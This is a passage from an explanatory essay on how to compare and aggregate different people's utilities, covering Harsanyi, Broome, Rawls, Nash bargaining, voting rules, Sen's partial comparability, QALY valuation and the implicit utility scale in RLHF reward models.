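| Being Ben in c | 10 | 12 |
| **Even chance of either, in c** | 5.0 | **6.0** |

Farah chooses b and Gil chooses c. Neither has broken a rule or favoured a friend. They disagree about how the two lives compare, and the gambles they would accept show this. Gil would give up being Ana in b for a gamble with more than a five-in-six chance of being Ben in c, and otherwise being Ben in a. Farah would refuse any such gamble, and would be indifferent between being Ana in b and being Ben in c for certain.

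Karni and Weymark point out that an observer's weights depend on which utility functions represent people's preferences, so Gil's factor of 1.2 does not by itself mean that he thinks Ben matters more.

The conditions also contain a judgment about fairness. Suppose Ana and Ben both need a medicine, there is only one dose, and the observer thinks it would do each of them equal good. If Ana gets the dose outright, the observer has a 50% chance of being the person who gets it. If a coin toss decides, the chance is still 50%. Many people think the toss is fairer, but Harsanyi's observer must be indifferent. *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem* (Grant and colleagues, 2010) traces this to the assumption that a lottery over who you are is no different from a lottery over what happens to you. If the observer may treat the two kinds of risk differently, similar axioms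 lead to a broader family of rules, which can account for fairness and for people's different attitudes to risk. If the observer must be indifferent between the two kinds, the rule is again Harsanyi's sum, which can account for neither.

### A shared human psychology

Harsanyi believed that careful observers would not disagree the way Farah and Gil do. He argued, most fully in 1977, that if Ana and Ben want different things, something in their genes, upbringing or circumstances must explain it. The psychological laws connecting such causes to preferences are the same for everyone, so we can include the causes in the description of each life. Observers would then compare "being Ben, with everything that made Ben who he is" with the corresponding description of Ana, and Harsanyi expected them all to rank these complete descriptions the same way.

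Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, replies that the argument confuses what shapes a preference with what the preference is about. Suppose people's preferences between comfort and excitement depend on their age, t, according to the formula

U = (t/100) × log(comfort) + (1 − t/100) × log(excitement).

The formula applies to everyone. Take a life with 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement. With natural logarithms, U rises from 3.77 at age 20 to 3.93 at age 60, which might seem to mean that the life is better for the older person. But dividing the formula by t/100 gives

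V = log(comfort) + (100/t − 1) × log(excitement),

which describes the same preferences at every age, and V falls from 18.85 to 6.55. Neither change tells us anything about whether it is better to be old, because age was never among the things being ranked.

Dividing by t/100 changes the unit of utility by an amount that differs from person to person, and Harsanyi's conditions leave the factors free to vary in just this way. A psychological law that predicts everybody's preferences from their causes will predict them equally well after we multiply each person's utilities by any positive number that depends on those causes. Even a complete science of preference would therefore not determine k.

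Broome also gives an example of observers who disagree. Broome would rather have an academic's life and character than a financial adviser's, because an academic has a slight chance of adding to knowledge. A financial adviser would probably prefer the opposite. Broome knows that an adviser would not care much about knowledge, but still cares about it when comparing the two lives, because imagining a different upbringing does not remove the effects of one's own.

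Broome finds a second argument mixed in with the causal one, that if I took on all of Ben's characteristics, nothing of me would be left, so his life would be exactly as good for me, or for anyone else, as it is for Ben. Broome accepts this but rejects the further claim that everyone must *prefer* whichever life is better. Preferences would be guaranteed to match the facts about which life is better only if they created those facts, and one observer's preference can hardly make Ben better off than Ana. If the facts are independent of preferences, people can misjudge them. For some pairs of lives, there may also be no fact about which is better, since no objective scale ranks every amount of knowledge against every amount of luxury. Informed and rational people can then still disagree.

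Broome has no doubt that we can compare people's well-being. In *Extended preferences* (1998), he says that ordinalism, the view that only preferences can provide information about well-being, doesn't allow such comparisons, and he treats this as a reason to reject it.

### Extended preferences

Extended preferences are preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in another. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, defend the idea against the doubt that anybody has such preferences, since one person cannot possibly be another. In their view, it makes perfect sense to say that John would rather be Queen Victoria than Spartacus, even though he will never have to choose. They understand this preference as a ranking of ways to be, not of impossible worlds in which John is identical to Victoria.

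Their objection concerns the principle of acceptance. They develop Broome's example with Olga, who values intellectual achievement more than money, and Neil, who values money more. Olga may think so little of a banker's values that, even if she had to have them, she would rather spend a frustrated life in a university. She would then rank lives with Neil's values differently from Neil. For an observer like Olga, V for being Neil is not a rescaled version of Neil's utility, so the theorem fails at its first step.

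Harsanyi defended acceptance as a form of consumer sovereignty, the principle that people's interests depend on their own preferences and not on what someone else thinks is good for them. Greaves and Lederman answer that Quinn can fully respect Petra's right to order meat and still prefer, if he were Petra with her tastes, to eat fish. This is a good reply if acceptance is meant to describe how rational people think. We can also treat acceptance as a rule that comes with the job, just as a judge must set aside a dislike of the defendant. Olga could follow such a rule, but her reason would be moral.

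Anyone who wants to derive comparisons of well-being from preferences alone has good reason to want acceptance to be true. Suppose Ana and Ben each prefer world w to world z for themselves, but everybody would rather be Ana in z than Ben in w, and Ben in z than Ana in w. If we respect both sets of preferences, the comparisons form a circle: Ana in w is better off than Ana in z, Ana in z is better off than Ben in w, Ben in w is better off than Ben in z, and Ben in z is better off than Ana in w. Acceptance prevents the circle by ruling out this combination of preferences.

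Greaves and Lederman argue that every way of dealing with the problem has a serious drawback. With ordinary standards of rationality, people like Olga are possible, acceptance is false, and the theory can conflict with what people want for their own lives. We could strengthen those standards so that a rational and informed person never contradicts the facts about who is better off. Acceptance would then be true, but wherever such people still disagreed, there would be no fact about who is better off, and we would lose almost all comparisons between people. If even one rational person considered education a curse, we could no longer say that an educated life is better than an otherwise identical life without education.

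The remaining possibility is to require rational preferences to match the facts completely, so that all observers must agree. But this theory is supposed to derive the facts about well-being from rational preferences, so the account is circular. Greaves and Lederman compare it to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, and then defining rational people partly as those who add correctly.

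If observers do disagree, someone has to combine their views. Suppose Farah's rate is 1 and Gil's is now 1.24. The average is 1.12, which is above the threshold of 10/9, so c wins. But we could equally well express the rates as the number of Ben's points that one of Ana's points is worth. Farah's rate is then 1 and Gil's is about 0.81, and their average is about 0.90. That corresponds to a k of 1.107, so b wins. Combining the rates of two impartial observers this way therefore also requires choosing a unit.

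The difficulty is general. In *Aggregating extended preferences*, also from 2016, Greaves and Lederman show that a close relative of Arrow's impossibility theorem applies to observers' rankings of lives. They recommend giving up the independence of irrelevant alternatives. They also note that if the combined ranking follows expected utility theory and respects unanimity, Harsanyi's aggregation theorem implies that it is given by a weighted sum of the observers' utilities. Somebody then has to choose weights for Farah and Gil, as with Ana and Ben.

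### Preferences shaped by social evolution

The economist Ken Binmore gives a different reason to expect agreement. *A Utilitarian Theory of Political Legitimacy* argues that moral philosophy has left the comparison of utilities unresolved, and that social evolution resolves it. Binmore expects evolutionary forces to give everybody in a society roughly the same "empathetic preferences", which then set the exchange rate between their utilities. Binmore (2006) describes imagining yourself in a stranger's place as a stylised version of something people already do without noticing when they settle small disputes with their peers. According to Seabright (2006), the mechanism is cultural. People pass norms on by teaching, persuading and copying one another, and the norms of successful societies spread.

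This could explain why members of a society agree on k, but agreement can have unfair origins. If people like Ana had dominated people like Ben for centuries, both groups might have learned to think it fair for Ben to lose one point so that Ana can gain half a point. A society with such a norm can still outcompete its neighbours, perhaps even because of the norm. Societies with separate histories could also settle on different rates, one agreeing with Farah and another with Gil, and they could not resolve the difference by appealing to evolution.

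Binmore understands fairness in purely naturalistic terms, so he need not accept that an evolved norm could fail some further standard. But someone who asks whether a scale is impartial wants to know whether people *should* accept it, and a history of how they came to accept it does not answer that question.

### Choosing a formula without knowing your values

Farah and Gil knew what Ana and Ben wanted, but a thicker veil could hide this too. People behind it would choose a normalisation formula without knowing what they would value, how cautious they would be, or which decisions they would face. Since they would have no tastes to protect, it seems they could choose impartially and let the formula determine k.

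To choose, they need a way to judge how well each formula would serve them. Suppose they measure success as a share of the range from their worst option to their best. For someone equally likely to be Ana or Ben, b is then worth 0.55 and c 0.50, so the range rule, which selects b, looks better. If they instead measure success in standard deviations above their worst option, b is worth 1.13 and c 1.27, so the variance rule, which selects c, looks better.

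This happens in every decision. If s is the chosen measure of spread, the prospect from behind the veil is

½ × (Ana's utility ÷ Ana's s) + ½ × (Ben's utility ÷ Ben's s).

That is half the total that the formula based on s maximises. Each formula is therefore best when judged in its own unit, so the people behind the veil must choose a unit before they can choose a formula.

They can still reject some procedures. Scaling each decision separately, for example, can leave everybody worse off, as it did with the three proposals that each took 10 points from a different person. They can reject this procedure without a common unit, because it is worse for each person on that person's own scale. But raising k from 1 to 1.27 helps people like Ben and harms people like Ana, so no argument of this kind can settle whether to raise it.

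They might instead count how often they would get the option they prefer. This needs no unit, but it gives a choice of ice cream the same importance as a choice of medical treatment, and it ignores how strongly they prefer each option, which the scale was supposed to capture. They could also judge each arrangement by the resources it would give them, assuming that money and freedom will be useful whatever they turn out to want.

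### Rawls and primary goods

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing principles for the basic institutions of their society from behind a veil of ignorance. The veil hides their race, gender, social status, assets, abilities and education and, as *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* notes, even their psychological dispositions. Rawls denied that they should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone, because they have no information about the odds, and not knowing the odds is different from knowing that they are equal. With so much at stake, he thought, they would choose the principle whose worst position is better than the worst position under any other, a policy known as maximin. Harsanyi objected in 1975 that someone who lived by maximin would turn down an excellent job in another city because the plane there might crash.

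Applying maximin to utilities would not avoid the problem of scale. On the original numbers, the lower of Ana's and Ben's utilities is 0 in a, 1 in b, 0 in c and 0 in d, so maximin chooses b. If we add 3 to all of Ana's utilities, which describes her preferences just as accurately, the lowest values become 0, 1, 3 and 3. Now b loses to both c and d, and c is better than d because Ben prefers it. Adding 3 would not change the ranking under Harsanyi's sum, because addition depends on how people's gains and losses compare, whereas maximin depends on how well off they are compared with one another.

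Rawls avoided this by comparing people's shares of primary goods. These are things people can be expected to want whatever else they want, such as rights, opportunities, income and the social conditions for self-respect. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* quotes his two principles. The first requires equal basic liberties for everyone. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they are attached to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged.

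Income has a public unit, so we can measure it without looking inside Ana's or Ben's mind. But someone still has to decide which goods count and how much income makes up for fewer opportunities. Rawls settles part of this by putting the basic liberties first. The measure also leaves out what people can do with their goods. If the dialysis patient and the occasional passenger have the same rights and income, they count as equally well off, although the patient needs far more to live an ordinary life. For many collective decisions, primary goods provide no way to rank the options. If a, b, c and d are designs for a park, Ana and Ben may have the same liberties and income under all four.

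### Experiments with an AI assistant

Harsanyi and Rawls also made different predictions about what people would choose. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, tested these predictions using principles for an AI system. They recruited 2,508 people online, of whom 2,101 passed the comprehension checks. Each participant harvested trees for a cash bonus in a group with three bots, which participants in most of the studies believed were human. The four fields varied from sparse to dense, and an AI assistant could help with the harvest.

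Participants chose between two principles for the assistant to follow. Under one, it would collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players with the best fields. Under the other, a prioritarian principle, it would collect trees for the most disadvantaged players. In half of the design, participants chose from behind a veil, before learning which field they had, while those in the control condition already knew.

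| Study | Participants | What was distinctive | Odds of a prioritarian choice, veil relative to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic design | 9.3 times |
| 2 | 890 | Larger and preregistered | 2.6 times |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game with avatars | 2.2 times |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 times |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant difference |

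The effect has the same direction in the first four studies, but its size is uncertain. In the first study, the confidence interval runs from 2.7 to 37.6. The null result in the fifth study suggests that wording matters, because participants saw charts of the same harvests but no sentence that mentioned disadvantaged players.

The researchers also assigned participants to a new field and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In the second study, among people who had chosen the prioritarian principle and now stood to lose by it, 66% of the veil group kept their choice, compared with 30% of the control group. Among those who had chosen to maximise and now stood to lose, only 29% of the veil group and 33% of the control group did so. Weidinger and colleagues attribute the pattern to thinking about fairness. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness accounted for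 51.2% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitudes to risk accounted for only 6.5%. But participants explained their choices after making them, so some may have mentioned fairness to justify choices made for other reasons.

These results are relevant to one sense of "impartial", namely acceptable to everyone. They suggest that people who choose before knowing their own position are more willing to stand by the choice when it turns out to disadvantage them.

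The experiments provide no evidence about k, because every participant earned the same bonus for the same number of trees. The design supplied a common unit, so participants only had to decide how to distribute the trees. Their choices also do not refute Harsanyi, whose observer maximises average utility rather than the average harvest. If an extra tree is worth more to someone with few trees, that observer may also help the people with the worst fields. To learn about k, researchers would have to give participants different tastes as well as different fields, then ask how much of one person's satisfaction should count as equal to a given amount of another's.

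Offering more principles also changes the result. In experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, 34 groups of five students chose between four principles for distributing income, without knowing which income class they would be in. Twenty-three groups chose to maximise average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, which is neither Rawls's principle nor simple maximisation. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, by Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), repeated the experiment with groups of language-model agents. The same principle won in 29 of 33 groups, and 9.1% of the groups failed to agree, compared with 20.6% of the student groups. The results differed between Chinese and American models, and agents working in Spanish kept more varied opinions than those working in English or Mandarin.

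The greater agreement among the agents is weak evidence that the principle is impartial. A veil makes people impartial by hiding which choice would benefit them. The students were playing for real money, but the agents' payoffs were only symbolic, so the agents had no self-interest for the veil to restrain.

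## Rules that need no common scale

The approaches so far are all attempts to justify an exchange rate k between Ana's points and Ben's. Other rules don't need k because they never add the two people's utilities. Ana and Ben could negotiate, vote or draw lots. They could also accept that nobody knows k exactly, and act only on conclusions that hold for every reasonable value. But b and c still favour different people, so choosing between them requires a basis other than the unit.

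### Nash bargaining

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two people should expect to gain from a negotiation if both are rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. The answer depends on the disagreement point, which is what each of them gets if they reach no agreement. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, summarise Nash's conditions as four axioms:

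- **Scale invariance**: multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number does not change the agreement.
- **Pareto optimality**: no available alternative is better for one person and at least as good for the other.
- **Symmetry**: if the two people's positions are interchangeable, they end up with equal utility.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives**: removing an option that they would not have agreed on changes nothing. (Arrow's condition of the same name is different.)

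Only one rule satisfies all four. Among the options and lotteries that leave nobody worse off than the disagreement point, it selects the one that maximises

(Ana's utility − her disagreement utility) × (Ben's utility − his disagreement utility).

If we double all of Ben's numbers, his gain from every option doubles. Every product then doubles too, so the same option still has the largest product.

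Suppose Ana and Ben consider lotteries that give b with probability p and c otherwise. Ana's expected utility is 10p and Ben's is 10 − 9p. If each gets 0 when they fail to agree, the product of their expected utilities is 10p × (10 − 9p), which is greatest when p is 5/9. Ana then expects 5.56 points and Ben expects 5. Multiplying Ben's utilities by 100, so that they are recorded as 0, 100, 1000 and 500, would change the product to 10p × (1000 − 900p), but the best p would still be 5/9.

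Nash's proof shows how the rule makes a trade-off without being given a common unit. We rescale both people's utilities so that each gains exactly 1 at the point with the largest product, which means dividing Ana's numbers by 5.56 and Ben's by 5. Option b is then worth 1.8 to Ana and 0.2 to Ben, and c is worth 0 to Ana and 2 to Ben. Each option totals 2, and no available option totals more. If Ana and Ben could divide 2 points however they liked, symmetry and Pareto optimality would give them 1 each. Ana can't actually get more than 1.8, but by the independence axiom, removing divisions they would not have chosen doesn't change the outcome.

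The calculation therefore produces a common unit, although it did not start with one. Each person's unit is their own gain from the agreement, which makes one of Ben's points worth 10/9 of one of Ana's. At this rate b and c tie, and the lottery then equalises the two gains.

Ana and Ben might reject the independence axiom because they think the most each could gain should affect what they agree to. In *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Pivato (2009) lists two other bargaining solutions that need no comparison between people. One, due to Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, gives both people the same fraction of their largest possible gain, which makes p equal to 10/19. The other, relative utilitarianism, selects b outright. All three results stay the same under any rescaling, so refusing to compare people's utilities doesn't lead to a single answer.

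### The default outcome

In the example, failing to agree left both people with 0. Changing this default changes the agreement, even if the options and preferences stay the same.

| If they fail to agree | Ana's default | Ben's default | Probability of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both get their worst outcome | 0 | 0 | 5/9 (0.56) |
| A coin toss decides between b and c | 5 | 5.5 | 1/2 (0.50) |
| Option d goes ahead | 0 | 5 | 5/18 (0.28) |
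| Option e goes ahead | −10 | 0 | 1/18 (0.06) |

If d is the default, Ben already has half of what he could hope for, so Ana has to offer him more. Option e, which nobody would choose, has no effect if it is merely on the list, but as the default it gives Ben nearly everything. A negotiator who can make failure worse for the other side therefore gets a better deal. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to negotiations that involve threats.

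This is sensible in a theory of negotiation. Nash described the symmetry axiom as expressing equal bargaining skill, not equal moral claims. But a committee that wants an impartial decision can't use the rule until it has justified a default. Ana and Ben have opposite interests in the choice of default, as they did in the choice of k.

Kaczmarek and colleagues take the default from people's entitlements. Like Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, they consider an agent who is unsure which moral theory is true. They imagine that each theory has a representative, who owns a share of the agent's budget proportional to the theory's probability. If the representatives can't agree, each spends their own share. In one case, without a deal, half the money would go to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, and the two would cancel out. Both representatives would rather fund malaria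 nets, so they agree to spend everything on nets.

We could treat ten residents the same way by giving each a tenth of the city's transport budget. Equal shares are a reasonable starting point, but choosing them is a judgment about distribution. They also leave the dialysis patient badly placed if a usable bus service costs more than a tenth of the budget and the patient has nothing to trade for part of the others' shares. Equal shares also don't work for a park design, which can't be divided.

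The rule also has distributive effects. Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing £100 and get nothing if they disagree. If Ana's utility equals the money she receives, and Ben's equals the square root of the money he receives because he is cautious about gambles, maximising the product of their utilities gives Ben only about £33.

The result also depends on how we group decisions, which Kaczmarek and colleagues call the main challenge for bargaining approaches. Suppose Ana and Ben disagree about a playground and a bench. Getting her way is worth 9 to Ana on the playground and 1 on the bench, and the reverse is true for Ben. If they bargain over each decision separately, with the worst outcome as the default, the rule recommends a coin toss both times and each expects 5 in total. If they bargain over both together, each wins the decision they care about more and gets 9. Adding utilities would produce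 this second result whether the decisions are made separately or together, for any relative weight k between 1/9 and 9.

### Lotteries and votes

Armstrong used random dictatorship to set a scale, but the person drawn by lot can instead make the decision directly. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) restates a theorem that Allan Gibbard proved in 1977. By this theorem, a rule that turns people's rankings into lotteries must be a random dictatorship if nobody can ever gain by misreporting their ranking and the rule never picks an option that is worse for everyone than some alternative. Only the version that gives everyone an equal chance of being drawn treats everybody alike.

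Gibbard's theorem assumes that nobody is indifferent between two options, but Ana is indifferent between a and b. Random serial dictatorship handles ties by having people choose in a random order. If Ana comes first, she narrows the list to a and b, and Ben then picks b. If Ben comes first, he picks c. Options b and c each get a probability of one half, whatever numbers we use for the two people's utilities.

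Majority voting and random dictatorship ignore how strongly people hold their preferences. Suppose 99 residents want a bus timetable that would save each of them a minute, and a dialysis patient needs a different one to get to treatment. A majority vote goes against the patient, and random dictatorship gives the patient a 1% chance. Neither result would change if the 99 were almost indifferent. We could defend both rules as giving everyone an equal say, with one vote or one lottery ticket each, but this relies on the judgment that the patient's greater need shouldn't affect the decision.

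Random dictatorship can also leave everyone worse off, by their own valuations, than a compromise would. Suppose Ana values three designs at 1, 0 and 0.9, and Ben values them at 0, 1 and 0.9. The random draw never selects the third design, because it is nobody's favourite. Ana and Ben each expect 0.5 from the draw but would get 0.9 from the third design, so both would prefer that design, and we can tell this without comparing their utilities. Gibbard's efficiency condition permits this loss because it applies only to the option that the draw selects.

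Random dictatorship is hard to improve on much without giving voters a reason to misreport their preferences. If all but k of n voters share a favourite, random dictatorship selects it with probability (n − k)/n. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) considers voters who may be nearly indifferent between their top two options. As the utility gap between those options shrinks towards zero, no rule that is efficient in Gibbard's sense and proof against misreporting can guarantee the shared favourite a higher probability.

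Ordinary voting lacks this protection against misreporting. It also leaves b and c tied in the example, with one vote each. The Borda count gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points for the four places in a ranking and splits the points for ties. Here b and c tie again, with 3.5 points each. The Borda count also has a built-in scale, because it treats each step down a ranking as equally large for everyone.

In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) argues that voting suits elections and committees but is a poor way to judge social welfare. People who don't vote have no influence, and votes contain no direct information about who is better off. Majority rule is least reliable for deciding how to share something. If three people each want as much cake as possible, any two can outvote the third and divide that person's slice, so every division loses to another.

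*Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts 2006) explains why, under Arrow's conditions, we can't improve on voting by collecting utility numbers without comparing them between people. A person's utility numbers add information to their ranking only when we compare one gap with another, which takes at least three options. Arrow's independence condition forbids using a third option to rank the other two. To use the extra information, we therefore have to weaken independence, as relative utilitarianism does, or allow comparisons between people.

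A procedure that uses no common scale can still weight people unequally. A competitive market doesn't require anyone to compare one buyer's satisfaction with another's, but *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* shows that its outcome maximises a weighted sum of utilities, with weights that follow the principle of "one dollar one vote". Voting counts people instead of dollars, which is fairer, but it still assigns weights.

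### Conclusions that hold for every reasonable rate

Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, objected that economists had considered only full comparability between people or none at all. Many everyday judgments fall in between. His Nobel lecture gives the example of the emperor Nero, whose gain from the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the total loss of all the other Romans. We can be confident of this without knowing exactly how much weight to give each person's utility. If Nero gained one unit and a million Romans lost one unit each, his unit would have to count for more than a million times as much as the average Roman's to justify the fire.

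Sen proposes specifying a set of admissible weights and ranking one option above another only if it has the higher total under all of them. For Ana and Ben, this rule eliminates a and d, which the Pareto condition had already ruled out. If we are sure only that k is between 0.5 and 1.1, b ranks highest, and if we are sure only that k is between 1.2 and 3, c does. When the range includes values on both sides of 10/9, the rule does not rank b against c. The six formulas give values of k from 0.83 to 1.43, so someone who considers all six reasonable can't use the rule to choose between b and c.

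Rough comparisons narrow the choice more when the options vary continuously. Suppose Ana and Ben are sharing a budget, each person's utility is the square root of their share, and k, the weight on Ben's utility relative to Ana's, is between 0.9 and 1.3. The Pareto condition accepts any division that spends the whole budget. Sen's method rules out giving Ben less than about 45% or more than about 63%. Pivato concludes more generally that even very weak assumptions about comparability can select relatively small parts of the Pareto frontier.

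The distributive judgment remains, but it is narrower. Someone has to defend the ends of the range, though not 1.27 against 1, and Ana would benefit from lowering the upper end to 1.1. In *Degrees of Cardinality and Aggregate Partial Orderings* (Blackorby 1975), a person's say over a pair of options grows with how strongly that person feels about it, relative to a norm that someone has to choose.

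Critics also object that incomplete rankings often make it unclear how and why we can compare some pairs of options and not others. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) raises this objection, but also shows that if we refuse all comparisons while still treating people alike and avoiding cycles, each individual has a kind of veto, and an option that almost everyone supports can't rank above the alternatives. That seems worse than having to defend a range.

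Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, bases rough comparisons on a ranking of combinations of a person's psychology and physical situation, which leaves many pairs unranked. If Zara is healthy and safe while Juan is suffering in a concentration camp, Zara is better off on any plausible account of well-being. If their circumstances are similar, we may be unable to say who is better off. Crude comparisons are enough for some important policies, such as moving money from the extremely rich to the very poor, or quarantining a few people to protect millions.

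Pivato adds that we already compare different minds when we think about our own lives. People remember being happier or less happy as teenagers, and they choose an education or therapy partly for its effect on who they will become. This is good evidence that some comparisons between minds make sense. It is weaker evidence for comparisons between different people, because Ana can't remember being Ben as she can remember being a teenager.

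*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) defines when people's utility functions count as comparable and uses the definition to justify adding them, but some combinations of utility functions don't meet it. Cato and Fleurbaey propose two rankings of allocations of goods that take fairness into account. Both are incomplete, but they avoid the strong value judgments that a complete ranking involves.

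A ranking can be incomplete because we don't know the true comparison or because there isn't one. Averaging the possible values of k isn't a reliable way to complete the ranking, because the result can depend on the choice of unit, as it did for Farah and Gil.

Either way, Ana and Ben still need a decision. If they keep the existing arrangement until the ranking is complete, they favour whoever benefits from it. They could instead toss a coin between b and c. A coin toss is easier to defend here than it was for the bus timetable, because they would use it only after finding that neither of them clearly has more at stake.

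## How the scale is set in health valuation and AI training

An organisation that compares thousands of options can't toss a coin every time a partial ranking doesn't settle which of two is better, so in practice somebody sets a scale. Health economists do this openly, by giving two fixed points the same values for everyone. Developers who train AI systems on people's choices often do it without noticing, because the scale comes with the statistical model they use.

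### Full health and being dead

Health economists often compare treatments by the quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) they produce. A year in full health counts as 1 QALY and a year in poorer health usually counts as less, so economists need a value for each state of health. A common way to find it is the time trade-off. An interviewer asks whether you would rather live ten years in moderate pain or a shorter time in full health, and adjusts the shorter time until you are indifferent. If you are indifferent at six years, moderate pain gets a value of 6/10, or 0.6.

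A state you consider equal to being dead gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative number. The method assumes that people would give up the same proportion of their time however much of it they had. Researchers average the answers of everyone they survey into a "value set", which economists apply to whole populations.

This is range normalisation with morally chosen endpoints, much as List suggested. Schneider and van Hout (2019), in *Interpersonal comparability of health state utilities*, suppose that the reason for it is fairness. The aim is to give every respondent the same weight, which does not require believing that everyone enjoys full health equally. Asking how much money people would pay would give rich people more weight, because they can pay more.

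Schneider and van Hout argue that the method fails by this standard. Some people refuse to give up any time to avoid poor health, while others would sacrifice many years to escape a minor problem. In British data on the EQ-5D-3L, a standard questionnaire for describing health, these differences explain a considerable part of the disagreement about values. People agree much more about the order of the states. Very few give the worst state a value of exactly 0, so one person's values may run from 1 down to 0.9 and another's from 1 down to 0 or below. The person with the wider range has more influence over how the states rank on average. Negative values make this worse because they have no natural lower limit. Researchers often cut them off at −1, but that still allows a range of 2.

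Schneider and van Hout give an example with two people, here called Hugo and Iris. Hugo is reluctant to trade away time and Iris is not.

| State | Hugo | Iris | Plain average | Schneider and van Hout's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full health | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Immobile | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| In pain | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Immobile and in pain | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

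Hugo would rather be immobile than in pain, and Iris the reverse. The plain average sides with Iris, although each of them prefers one state to the other by a third of their own range. The alternative method has four steps:

1. Rescale each person's values so that their worst health state is 0 and full health is 1.
2. Average the rescaled values.
3. Average the widths of the original ranges, which gives 0.65 here.
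4. Shrink the averaged scale to that width, keeping full health at 1.

Immobility and pain then tie. Schneider and van Hout had not tried the method on real data when they wrote their 2019 draft. They expected it to change a value set only if people who readily trade away time also have different health priorities from people who don't.

A narrow range is ambiguous. Hugo may not mind illness much, or he may mind it a great deal but want to stay alive for his family. Schneider and van Hout find the second explanation more plausible when all of a person's values are close to 1, but the time trade-off can't distinguish between the two.

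The method can also override a unanimous preference. Suppose Hugo's value for pain were 0.71 instead of 0.80. Ten years in pain would then be worth 7.1 healthy years to him and 6.7 to Iris, so both would choose them over six healthy years. Under the four-step method, pain gets a value of about 0.58, so the ten years are worth only 5.8 healthy years and the value set ranks the six healthy years higher. A plain average gives 6.9 and can't reverse their shared preference, because it always lies between the two people's own values.

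Equalising everyone's distance from full health to the worst state means that their distances from full health to being dead are no longer equal. Schneider and van Hout's choice suits a decision between a painkiller and a mobility aid, where nobody's life is at stake, while the usual choice of equalising the distance to being dead suits a decision between a painkiller and a drug that prolongs life. Economists use QALYs for both kinds of decision, so they have to favour one kind.

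### Choice noise as a unit

Most developers of language models use reinforcement learning from human feedback. They show people, called annotators, two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score, to these choices, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The usual way to fit the scores is the Bradley–Terry model, in which

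probability of choosing x over y = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(u(x) − u(y))).

If two answers have equal utility, the annotator picks each half the time. The annotator picks the better answer 73% of the time when the gap in utility is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 95% when it is 3. These percentages follow from assuming that random noise of a fixed size is added to each utility whenever the annotator chooses. The size of the noise therefore sets the unit of utility. This unit is close to psychologists' just-noticeable difference, whose 75% threshold corresponds to a gap of about 1.1.

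Suppose Ana picks the answer she likes better 95% of the time and Ben does so 73% of the time. If we fit the model to each of them separately, the utility gap between the answers is about 2.9 for Ana and 1 for Ben. Ana may care about three times as much, or Ben may have been tired or unfamiliar with the subject. Doubling both his utilities and the noise in his choices would not change how often he picks each answer. The model rules out differences in noise by assuming that it is equal for everyone. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) makes this assumption explicitly. When we add up the fitted utilities, it acts as a normalisation that gives more weight to people who choose more consistently.

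Developers usually pool all annotators' choices and fit one set of scores, as if everyone shared a single utility function. Aouad and colleagues show that when utilities depend on features of the answers and the differences between answers follow a normal distribution, the pooled fit ranks answers by a weighted average of individual utilities. Each person's weight is the average variance of their choices, so people whose choices are more consistent get less weight. Someone who picks an answer with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.05 when p is 95%.

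In Aouad and colleagues' model, a person's weight shrinks as their utilities grow, and their contribution, which is the product of the two, levels off without falling to zero. Doubling the utilities of a person whose gaps have a standard deviation of 1 increases that person's contribution by about half. If the standard deviation is already 5, doubling adds less than 5%. They therefore overstate this effect when they conclude that people with extremely strong preferences are eventually ignored.

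For people whose choices are almost always consistent, the contribution is proportional to their utilities divided by the standard deviation of those utilities, which is variance normalisation. For people whose choices are almost random, the weights are nearly equal, and pooling adds up utilities in units of noise. A developer who hires more careful annotators therefore moves towards variance normalisation, probably without meaning to.

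The effect can reverse a decision. In an example from Aouad and colleagues, 70% of users prefer a new option to the old one by 1 unit, and the other 30% prefer the old one by M units. If M is 10, the new option wins 51% of comparisons and gets the higher score, although switching to it lowers average utility by 2.3 units. The win rate is still 51% if M is 1,000.

Aouad and colleagues propose a different fitting method, the sign estimator, which recovers the ranking by average utility as long as people's departures from the average are symmetric. In simulations with artificial users modelled on real people, it reduced disagreement with the population's true average preferences from 12% to 8%. It doesn't guarantee the right result in the example, because the departures there are asymmetric. It also estimates an average of utilities measured in units of noise, so it doesn't change how a steady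 chooser is compared with a distracted one.

### Borda scores and near-duplicates

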